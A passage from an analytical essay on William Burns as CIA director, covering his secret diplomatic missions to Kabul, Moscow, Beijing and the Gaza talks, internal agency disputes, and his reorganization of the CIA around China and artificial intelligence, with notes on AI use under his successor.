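Burns uses the term "intelligence diplomacy" to describe intelligence officers using their contacts with allies and adversaries to support policy. The practice predates the term. George Tenet, as CIA director, wrote a ceasefire plan for Israelis and Palestinians in 2001, and Mike Pompeo met Kim Jong Un in Pyongyang in 2018.

One reason to send a CIA director rather than a Secretary of State is to avoid implying recognition, a government's formal acceptance that another is the lawful authority in its country. A meeting does not confer recognition in law, but a Secretary of State who shook hands with an insurgent leader would seem to be offering it. A CIA director can arrive without cameras, and his government can decline to confirm the visit. He also has direct access to the president, and in many authoritarian states the security chiefs he meets are more powerful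 than the foreign minister.

At the hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich asked Burns how he would use his diplomatic experience. Burns talked about cooperation between ambassadors and CIA station chiefs. He did not mention carrying messages for the president, which became the most visible part of his job.

### Kabul, August 2021

On April 14, 2021, the day Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan, Senator Susan Collins asked Burns what would happen if the Taliban made large gains. Burns spoke mostly about terrorism, according to a transcript published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2021). He said that neither al-Qaeda nor the Islamic State's Afghan branch could then attack the United States from Afghanistan, but that both wanted to regain the ability. It was "simply a fact", he said, that the U.S. government would be less able to collect intelligence and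 act on it once the troops left. He saw a "significant risk", though the CIA would keep "a suite of capabilities" to detect a revival. He mentioned the Afghan government's capacity only as one of several unknowns.

In a May 17 report titled "Government at Risk of Collapse Following U.S. Withdrawal", Burns's analysts at the CIA estimated that President Ashraf Ghani's government would fall by the end of the year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted by AllSides (2021). In July, the agency found that the government had lost control of the roads into Kabul and that its viability was in serious jeopardy, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

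Biden sounded far more confident. On July 8, a reporter asked him about an intelligence assessment that the Afghan government would probably collapse. Code and Dagger's *Afghanistan Analysis* quotes Biden's reply: "That is not true. They did not reach that conclusion." Biden's answer was defensible only because the agencies disagreed. Under his written commitment to the Senate, Burns should have raised the matter with Biden privately, but neither man has disclosed whether Burns did. Two weeks after Biden's remarks, Burns told NPR that the trend lines were "certainly troubling" but that many outcomes were possible.

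The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, while American troops were still in the country. Eight days later Burns flew there to meet Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's de facto leader. CBS News' *CIA director held secret meeting with Taliban leader in Kabul* (2021) notes that the CIA and Pakistani intelligence had arrested Baradar in Karachi in 2010 and he went free in 2018, when Washington wanted a negotiating partner. On the day of the meeting, according to The Hill's *CIA director met secretly with Taliban leader in Kabul*, the State Department's spokesman said American officials had not engaged Baradar because their talks with the Taliban were only "tactical".

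Neither side has published what they said. The most urgent matter, according to Michigan Public (2021), was whether the airlift from Kabul's airport could continue past August 31. The Taliban had called an extension a "red line", and they refused one the next day. On August 26, an Islamic State bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport gate. The Taliban let the flights continue until the last American plane left on August 30, by which time the airlift had carried out more than 120,000 people. If Burns went to ask for more time, he failed, but he may have helped keep the Taliban cooperative for one more week. The visit did not lead to recognition of the Taliban government, which no country granted until Russia did in July 2025.

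Whether the fall of Kabul was an intelligence failure is disputed. POGO's *The Bunker* quotes General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that he had seen nothing to indicate a collapse "in 11 days". According to Daily Sabah's summary, the *Journal* reviewed nearly two dozen assessments from four agencies and found that none predicted an imminent fall. One from June estimated that the Taliban could take up to two years to gain full control. Burns later said that he was proud of the analysis, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA director ‘proud’ of Afghanistan analysis despite disastrous Taliban takeover*. iNFOnews' *Misread warnings helped lead to chaotic Afghan evacuation* reports that some officers also rejected the charge of failure.

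The CIA correctly predicted that the Afghan government would fall, but its date was off by more than four months. That error mattered greatly to anyone planning an evacuation. Still, a forecast of collapse by December was reason enough to start moving Afghan allies out in May, and the first special flight for them didn't reach the United States until the end of July. Most of the blame for the delay therefore belongs to the people who read the forecast.

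Burns's promise about the "suite of capabilities" held up better. In July 2022 a CIA drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on a balcony in Kabul. The strike also showed that al-Zawahiri had felt safe enough to live there.

### Moscow, November 2021

That autumn, American intelligence obtained Russia's plans for a full invasion of Ukraine. At the start of November, Biden sent Burns to Moscow, where he had been ambassador, to talk to Putin. Putin was in Sochi, isolating to avoid Covid, so Burns spoke to him by telephone. He met Putin's advisers in person, including Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the security council.

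Burns described the conversation fifteen months later, when he accepted a diplomacy prize at Georgetown University. According to the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy's transcript, *Trainor Award Ceremony Honoring CIA Director William J. Burns*, he said he had laid out "in an unusual amount of detail" what Washington knew of the plan and what would happen if Putin carried it out. He left thinking Putin had "just about made up his mind". John Sullivan, the American ambassador, who was with Burns, found Patrushev undeterred and confident in Russia's strength.

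Burns's warning could deter Putin only if Putin expected the consequences of an invasion to outweigh the gain. Burns thought Putin believed that his chance to control Ukraine was slipping away and that he could win quickly. A leader who expects to take a capital in days will assume that other countries will get used to it, as they largely had after Russia annexed Crimea. Burns could threaten sanctions, a stronger NATO and arms for Ukraine, but not American troops, which Biden publicly ruled out in December 2021.

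Zelensky wanted sanctions before the invasion, but the administration answered that sanctions would lose their deterrent effect once imposed. The best argument that deterrence could have worked is that sending Ukraine more weapons that autumn might have changed Putin's estimate of how hard the war would be. A better speech from Burns would not have been enough. His visit still had value because Putin could not later believe that he had surprised anyone.

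### Declassification and the war

The administration then used strategic declassification, giving selected intelligence to allies and the press after removing anything that would reveal how it was obtained. In early December 2021, it released an estimate that Russia was preparing up to 175,000 troops. In January, it said Russia had placed saboteurs to stage an attack on its own proxies in eastern Ukraine, and in February, it said Russia planned a fake atrocity video with corpses and actors playing mourners.

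Reporters asked for proof of the video, as they had reason to after the false claims about Iraq's weapons, but the State Department would not give any. Russia never released such a video, which could mean that the disclosure stopped it or that the plan was never firm. There is better evidence of staging in a video released on February 18, in which the Russian-backed leader in Donetsk urgently appealed for civilians to flee. Its file data showed that he had recorded it two days earlier.

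Russia invaded on February 24 despite the disclosures, but they left few people in the West believing Putin's pretexts. Allies who had doubted the warnings joined in sanctions within days. Burns told his Georgetown audience that the aim was to deny Putin "the false narratives" he had often used before. The method worked unusually well because the intelligence was right. A wrong forecast published with the same confidence would make the next warning much harder to believe.

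Burns went to Kyiv in January 2022 and told Zelensky that Russian forces would try to kill him and would seize Hostomel airfield, just outside the city, to fly in troops. Russian forces landed at Hostomel on the first morning of the invasion, but Ukrainian soldiers fought for the airfield and damaged the runway, and the transport planes never came.

American intelligence was much worse at judging what would happen next. Milley reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. At Georgetown, Burns blamed the failed attack on Putin's "fatally flawed" assumptions, but many in Washington had also expected a quick Russian victory.

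Within seven months, analysts had overrated the Afghan army and underrated Ukraine's. Satellites and intercepts can show where troops and tanks are, but not whether soldiers will hold their positions when ordered to. The CIA specializes in recruiting people who might know, so it shares the blame for both mistakes, although no public record shows exactly what it predicted for Kyiv. King complained in May 2022 that a better forecast would have brought Ukraine more help sooner.

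In November 2022 Biden sent Burns to Ankara to see Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russian troops were retreating from Kherson, and Washington feared that Putin might use a tactical nuclear weapon. Burns said in 2024 that the risk that autumn had been genuine. He warned Naryshkin of the consequences of using one, told him Russia was wrong to think it could outlast Ukraine and its supporters, and raised the cases of Americans in Russian prisons. Russia did not use such a weapon, but China and India had also objected publicly to nuclear threats, so it is unclear how much the Ankara meeting contributed.

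### Beijing, May 2023

Burns made a secret trip to Beijing in May 2023, when relations with China were at a low point. An American fighter had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February, and Blinken had canceled a visit over it. The United States had an ambassador in Beijing, R. Nicholas Burns, but neither government wanted to look as though it was asking for talks. William Burns met his intelligence counterparts and urged them to keep communication open. He later said in his Ditchley lecture that such channels guard against "unnecessary misunderstandings and inadvertent collisions".

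Blinken went to Beijing that June, and the two militaries resumed high-level contact after Biden met Xi Jinping in November. Burns's trip probably made both easier, though other officials were also meeting their Chinese counterparts that spring.

In July 2023 Biden made Burns a member of his cabinet. Trump had given the CIA director cabinet rank, and Biden had taken it away in 2021. The promotion brought no new powers, but it was a sign of how much Biden relied on him.

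### Gaza, 2023–2025

Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023 and took about 250 hostages. The United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organization and would not negotiate with it directly. Israel gave much of the negotiating to David Barnea, head of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service. Egypt dealt with Hamas through its own intelligence chief, and Qatar, which housed Hamas's political office, through its prime minister. Burns, who had known the region for forty years, was a natural choice to join these three. Qatar and Egypt took proposals to Hamas officials abroad, who had to get answers from Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader hiding in Gaza, so a single exchange could take days.

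The talks first produced a truce from November 24 to December 1, during which Hamas released 105 hostages and Israel released 240 Palestinian prisoners. Burns then traveled between Paris, Cairo, Doha and other capitals for more than a year without reaching another agreement. Hamas wanted a guaranteed end to the war and an Israeli withdrawal, while Israel wanted the hostages back and the freedom to resume fighting.

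In May 2024 Hamas said it had accepted a proposal, but Israel said the text was not the one it had approved. American officials blamed Egyptian intelligence for altering it, which Egypt denied. Biden then published a three-stage plan. By July Hamas had dropped its demand for an advance promise of a permanent ceasefire, and Benjamin Netanyahu insisted on keeping troops along Gaza's border with Egypt. In September Burns said the outcome depended on political will and leaders on both sides had to make hard choices.

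Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire on January 15, 2025. Brett McGurk, Biden's Middle East coordinator, and Steve Witkoff, Trump's incoming envoy, led the last round of talks. The ceasefire began on January 19, the day before Burns left office. In its first stage, Israel and Hamas exchanged 33 Israeli hostages for about 1,900 Palestinian prisoners. Israel resumed the war in March, before the second stage could begin.

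The January terms closely resembled Biden's plan of the previous May, so the delay had not come from a lack of workable terms. Netanyahu's defenders say Hamas gave way only because Israel had killed Sinwar and crippled Hamas's Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. His critics reply that he kept adding conditions to hold his coalition together, and that Trump's return forced him to stop. Under either explanation, a mediator had little control over the deciding factors. Burns could press Israel only as hard as Biden would let him, and Biden kept supplying most of the weapons Israel asked for.

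### Should a CIA director be an envoy?

Burns said at Georgetown that CIA officers "support policy makers" and do not make policy. That description fits his Moscow trip well. The message he delivered was largely intelligence, and he was well placed to explain it because his agency had gathered much of it. There were also good reasons for discretion in Kabul and Beijing.

It fits Gaza less well. Burns spent fifteen months bargaining over prisoner lists and troop withdrawals, so he was helping to make policy, whatever his title. He also led the analysts who had to tell the president whether the deal could work, and who might hesitate to write that their boss's project was hopeless. King had described this danger. No public evidence shows that it distorted the CIA's reports on Gaza, but those reports are secret.

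Burns's missions are also hard to reconcile with his complaint in *The Back Channel* that presidents neglected the State Department. In April 2022 he reportedly traveled to Saudi Arabia to ask Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman for more oil, a job for an ambassador or an energy official. Saudi Arabia and its partners cut production that October. Sending a trusted spy chief on such errands gives a president less reason to build up the diplomatic corps.

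### Complaints from inside the agency

Burns had told senators that he would have "no higher priority" than taking care of CIA employees. The agency most clearly failed them in its handling of sexual assault. In 2022 a trainee reported that a male colleague had tried to strangle her with a scarf and kiss her in a stairwell at headquarters. A Virginia judge convicted him of assault in 2023. At least two dozen women took complaints to Congress or other authorities, and some said that CIA officials had discouraged them from going to the police. The CIA later dismissed the trainee and denied her claim that this was retaliation.

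The House Intelligence Committee concluded in April 2024 that the CIA had failed to handle such cases professionally or consistently and had rarely punished offenders. By then Burns had created an office to prevent and respond to assault, led by a specialist from outside the agency, and the CIA cited it as evidence of reform. Many of the problems predated Burns, but the main changes came after the women had gone to Congress, two years into his tenure.

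The other dispute concerned "Havana syndrome", the dizziness, headaches and other symptoms that American officials first reported in Cuba in 2016. At his confirmation hearing, Burns promised to find out who was responsible for "the attacks". By April 2021 he was calling them "incidents" and asking what had caused them. He tripled the number of medical staff working on the cases and said he had cut the wait for treatment at Walter Reed military hospital from over eight weeks to under two.

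In January 2022 the CIA reported that a worldwide campaign by a foreign power was unlikely to be behind Havana syndrome. It found that illness, stress or environmental causes explained most of about 1,000 cases, but it could not explain about two dozen. Burns insisted that his officers' suffering was real whatever the cause. In March 2023 most of the intelligence agencies involved judged a foreign role "very unlikely". Many patients felt that the CIA had abandoned them.

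Two congressional reports in December 2024 supported parts of their complaint. Republicans on a House subcommittee found it increasingly likely that a foreign adversary had caused some cases and accused the agencies of obstructing their inquiry. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that CIA patients had faced delays and obstacles to care. The CIA replied that its help had never depended on whether a foreign government was to blame. The Senate's criticism is more damaging for Burns because he had promised prompt care even if the cause was unknown. On January 10, 2025, ten days before he left, five of seven agencies still thought a foreign role very unlikely, while the other two had become slightly more open to the idea that a foreign government had a weapon that could cause such symptoms.

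## Reorganizing the CIA for China and artificial intelligence

In the spring of 2021, Burns ordered reviews of the four priorities he had named to the Senate. On October 7, the CIA (2021) announced that, as a result, it would open a mission center for China and another for technology and transnational issues, and appoint its first Chief Technology Officer.

### The new centers and the money

A mission center brings together officers from across the CIA, including analysts, engineers and the people who recruit spies, to work on one country, region or issue. John Brennan, Obama's last CIA director, introduced these centers in 2015. A CIA explainer lists eleven, most of them for regions. The East Asia center had covered China, but that arrangement made less sense once Chinese companies were building ports in Africa and phone networks in Latin America. "China is really global," a senior official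 said, according to NTD's *CIA Creates New Mission Group to Counter Threats From China*.

The official considered Iran and North Korea regional problems. Burns merged their separate centers, which the first Trump administration had created, into the units for the Middle East and East Asia. This helped make the China center the only mission center devoted to a single country, as he described it at Ditchley.

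The Transnational and Technology Mission Center had a broader mission, covering emerging technologies, economic security, climate change and global health, which have little in common except that they cross borders. Burns presented it at Ditchley mainly as a way to work with private companies, because he thought the CIA would fall behind China without them. He also called CIA Labs, which does research with universities and companies, "another new program", though the agency had launched it in 2020, before he arrived.

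The following April, the CIA appointed Nand Mulchandani to the technology post (CIA, 2022). He had co-founded several startups and then served as acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His job was to find useful inventions outside the agency and write a strategy for adopting them. A new fellowship brought in technologists for a year or two, much as Burns had urged the State Department to do in 2019.

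Burns liked to say that "priorities aren't real unless budgets follow them". At Ditchley he said that the share of the CIA's budget supporting work on China had more than doubled in two years. In September 2024 he said that spending on China had tripled in three years and now made up about 20 percent of the budget, according to a CIA transcript (2024). He repeated those figures in an exit interview with NPR (2025). The figures imply that China took up only 7 or 8 percent of the budget in 2021, though American officials had been calling it their main rival for years.

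Nobody outside the government can check this, because the CIA's budget is secret. Some of the increase may also come from relabeling existing work. If an officer in Nairobi watches Chinese port deals, the agency can count her salary under Africa or under China.

Retraining people takes longer than moving money. In NPR's *With the China Mission Center, the CIA refocuses* (2021), the host asked what would happen to the Arabic and Farsi speakers the agency had recruited for its wars. Reporter Greg Myre replied that some might move to other parts of the CIA, but that switching from expertise on the Middle East to China was a big change. Burns said in 2025 that the CIA had hired and trained more Mandarin speakers, but gave no number.

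China's foreign ministry attributed the new center to Cold War thinking. It reacted more sharply in July 2023, promising to take all measures necessary to protect national security after Burns told the Aspen Security Forum that the CIA had made progress in rebuilding its human intelligence in China. In August China's civilian spy service, the Ministry of State Security, publicized the cases of two Chinese citizens it accused of working for the CIA. It said American officers had recruited one in Italy and the other in Japan. Burns's remark may have encouraged potential sources, but it also gave Chinese counterintelligence a reason to search harder for spies.

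### Spying in a city full of cameras

The CIA had many lost sources to replace. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned about twenty CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Around the time of the reorganization, the agency told its stations worldwide that it had lost dozens of informants in several countries, according to press reports summarized in AFP's *CIA steps up spying contest with China with new unit*.

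Ubiquitous technical surveillance, the constant tracking of people by cameras, phones and data, was making such losses more likely. An officer on the way to meet a source traditionally takes a long, winding route so that anyone following has to show himself. That doesn't work against a fixed camera. Software can also search stored footage months later for everyone who came near a suspected traitor, so an officer can be identified even if no one suspected him at the time. Phones leave a second record, and a gap in it is also a clue, because few people leave their phones at home.

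Mulchandani told a technology forum that this surveillance was "really, really killing us out in the field" (The Washington Times, 2024). AI makes the problem worse because a security service no longer needs thousands of people to watch the footage.

Later writers often misinterpret a sentence about this problem in the Ditchley lecture. Burns said the CIA was going through "the most profound transformation of espionage tradecraft since the Cold War". Global Government Forum's *'We have to do it faster and better than they do'* (2023) presents this as a remark about harnessing AI. In the official transcript, the sentence introduces a passage on smart cities, cameras and the danger of meeting sources, and Burns doesn't turn to AI until three paragraphs later. The article's headline also misapplies his words, which were about exploiting open-source (publicly available) information, not AI as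 such.

The correction matters because Burns was describing a threat that the CIA's oldest activity already faced, while his claims for AI in the same lecture were more modest and mostly about analysts. He also called the current technological revolution more profound than the industrial revolution or the dawn of the nuclear age, but he was referring to chips and quantum computing as well as AI.

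He thought the CIA could turn some of the same technology against its rivals. In *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, Burns and Moore (2024) wrote that their services were training AI to "red team" their own operations, which means playing the enemy. The AI would presumably search travel, phone and camera records for anything that might give an officer away, so that the officer could change it before an enemy found it.

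The CIA also moved some first contacts online. In 2023 it posted a video on Telegram telling Russians how to reach it through the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and hides users' locations. Burns said the video had 2.5 million views in the first week. In October 2024 the agency posted similar instructions in Mandarin, Persian and Korean. A volunteer who makes contact this way avoids surveillance cameras at first, but he still has to trust his own computer, and the CIA has to work out whether he is a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer.

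### More than anyone can read

The second problem was abundance. A CIA analyst who follows the Chinese army might have satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from spies, along with a huge volume of Chinese articles, procurement notices and videos. No team can read it all. From what the CIA and its officials have said publicly, AI was meant to help in roughly this order:

1. Software transcribes and translates the incoming material.
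2. A model searches it for items that bear on the analyst's question, or for patterns too spread out for a person to notice.
3. A language model summarizes what it found and points to the originals.
4. The analyst reads the originals that matter, decides how far to trust them, and writes a judgment for the president or other policymakers.

The best-known tool for this is Osiris, a chatbot for open-source material that the CIA disclosed in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. It writes annotated summaries and answers analysts' follow-up questions. By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it. Mulchandani told the Associated Press that Osiris ran on several companies' models, which he would not name. That same month he said the CIA was also building its own large language models. He advised his teams not to commit early to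 any product, because something new would appear two weeks later.

*The New York Times* reported in January 2025 that another chatbot lets analysts talk to imitations of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It may help an analyst think of questions, but its answers are much weaker as evidence of what a leader will do, since they can draw only on what the CIA already knows or believes about him. A chatbot playing Putin in 2021 might well have repeated the common view that he was bluffing.

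Richard Moore, then the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, described a more practical use of language models when he appeared with Burns in September 2024. He said the models could search an "ocean of extremist bilge" for the vocabulary that members of a terrorist group used, so that an officer could approach one of them without sounding like an outsider.

Errors can enter at each of the first three steps. Language models sometimes invent facts, and Mulchandani compared them to a "crazy, drunk friend" who may have a good idea but needs checking. Links to the originals help analysts catch invented facts, because they can look up the source and see that it doesn't support the claim. The links help much less with omissions, because if the model wrongly leaves out a document at the second step, the analyst will probably never learn that it existed.

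AI helps most where the CIA already has the information. Reading their files better would not have corrected the agencies' misjudgments of the Afghan and Ukrainian armies, because no unread file showed whether the soldiers would fight.

### Assistant or replacement?

Burns spoke about AI with growing confidence over fourteen months. At Ditchley in July 2023, he said that AI, "when harnessed properly", could find patterns that the human mind can't and free officers' time for judgment. In *Spycraft and Statecraft*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in January, Burns (2024) wrote that the CIA was "developing new AI tools" to digest its material faster. That September, he and Moore wrote in the *Financial Times* that their services were already using generative AI to summarize, come up with ideas and find key facts "in a sea of data".

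His view of the analyst's role did not change. "AI won't replace human analysts, but it is already empowering them," he wrote in the essay. Answering questions on the day of the *Financial Times* article, he said AI would let "our best human analysts" concentrate on the "so what" question of why a president should care about a piece of news and what he can do about it. The word "best" leaves room for doubt about the others. If software does the summarizing and translating, the agency may need fewer junior analysts, who have traditionally learned judgment by doing that work.

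Burns also argued that some secrets would always need a human to collect them. This argument is stronger, but it applies to spies and their handlers, since a Chinese official who is thinking of betraying his government may want to meet someone in person first. It doesn't apply to analysts at headquarters, and Burns gave no evidence that a model could never answer the "so what" question well. Accountability is a better reason to keep analysts. A president deciding whether to order a bombing can ask an analyst how she knows what she claims, and the agency can hold her responsible for the answer.

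Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, argued in *Foreign Affairs* at the start of 2023 that the United States needed a separate agency for open-source intelligence, since agencies built around secrets would always treat public information as second-best. Burns's reforms kept that work inside the CIA. Osiris suggests that the agency took public information more seriously than Zegart feared, but the search tool's popularity doesn't show how much weight the agency gave its results compared with stolen documents.

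### Competing with China and governing AI

Burns called technology the main arena for competition with China. Mulchandani disliked the word "race" because it implied a finish line, so he spoke of an "infinite race". For Burns, competing mostly meant working with American companies, because they gave the United States its advantage. Asked in 2024 whether China was getting around American export controls on advanced chips, he said only that the administration's measures "had some impact". On January 20, 2025, the day he left office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the best that American companies then sold.

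Burns also warned against underestimating Chinese spies. In his exit interview, he called Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies, "pretty sophisticated" and mentioned another, Volt Typhoon, that targeted infrastructure.

Burns said much less about governing AI. At Ditchley he called technology both a main arena of competition and a field in which "some basic partnership is crucial to set rules of the road". He did not say what the rules should be or who should write them, though the context suggests the partners would have to include China. Later in the lecture he said technological leadership was critical to setting rules that protect "our interests and our values". These aims are in tension, because rivals that each want to write the rules from a position of strength have a reason to get ahead before they negotiate.

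The *Financial Times* article does not discuss the subject. On stage that day, the newspaper's editor, Roula Khalaf, asked Burns whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) should have a kill switch in case it "goes rogue". "Yeah," he replied. "I mean I think there are huge challenges." He then talked about the CIA's investments and its competition with China. His answer hardly amounts to a position on AI safety.

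His job partly explains the vagueness, since a CIA director does not negotiate technology treaties. Other American officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a rule of the road in Burns's sense, though a narrow one, and nothing public shows that he was involved in it. He had wanted diplomats to lead on such rules since 2019, but he proposed none in public during his four years as director, when he had access to secret evidence.

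### AI at the CIA since Burns

Burns returned to these subjects in *America in a World of Upheaval*, a *Foreign Affairs* podcast of April 2, 2026. Audible introduces it with his claim from the 2024 essay that the United States faced a moment as consequential as the dawn of the Cold War. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), he still counted rapid technological change among the reasons, along with competition with China and Russia. But his main worry was now American policy, and he described the turn away from alliances as "slow motion major power suicide". This follows from the essay, where he had called the CIA's foreign partners an asset that its "lonelier rivals" lacked.

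His successor, John Ratcliffe, took over on January 23, 2025. He kept China and technology as the top priorities but discarded part of Burns's structure. In October 2025 he made the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the CIA's hacking operations, a mission center. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), a news digest, reports that the CIA dissolved the Transnational and Technology Mission Center in the same reorganization and passed its work to other units. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact, which had been much of the old center's purpose.

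Ratcliffe criticized the agency he inherited most sharply for being slow. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that buying a new technology for the whole agency had taken as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. If so, Burns's technology chief, Mulchandani, had to rely on a purchasing process that could take about three years in a field he expected to change every two weeks. Ratcliffe has an interest in making his predecessor look slow, and Osiris shows that the CIA could sometimes move faster. But delays that long would have cancelled much of the benefit of hiring Mulchandani.

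The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* describes Ratcliffe as cutting the purchasing process to roughly six months, but his prepared text gives six months as a goal for most purchases. He also counted nearly 400 purchases in half a year, though that figure means little unless we know how many were large.

His deputy, Michael Ellis, went further on AI in a speech on April 9, 2026. The CIA had tested 300 AI projects in the past year, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Within two years it would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms to help draft assessments, check findings and spot trends. Officers would eventually run teams of AI agents. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," which seems consistent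 with Burns's own view.

In the same speech, however, Ellis disclosed that the CIA had used AI to produce its first intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Under Burns, AI prepared material, but writing the report was reserved for people. One automated report does not make analysts redundant, and if it only condensed routine material, it was a small step from what Osiris already did. The Biden administration had anticipated automated analysis in a framework issued in October 2024, which barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned the reader.

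Ratcliffe agreed with Burns that good intelligence needs human judgment, but he was more alarmed about the technology itself. He told the June summit that it would not be misplaced to call the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He concluded that the CIA should move fast, take "smart risks" and correct its course along the way. That advice is reasonable for adopting a translation tool, but it fits his nuclear comparison badly, since the nuclear powers found that they also needed hotlines, inspections and treaties with their enemies. Burns, who had also compared the new technology to the nuclear age, concluded that the rivals would have to agree on some rules.
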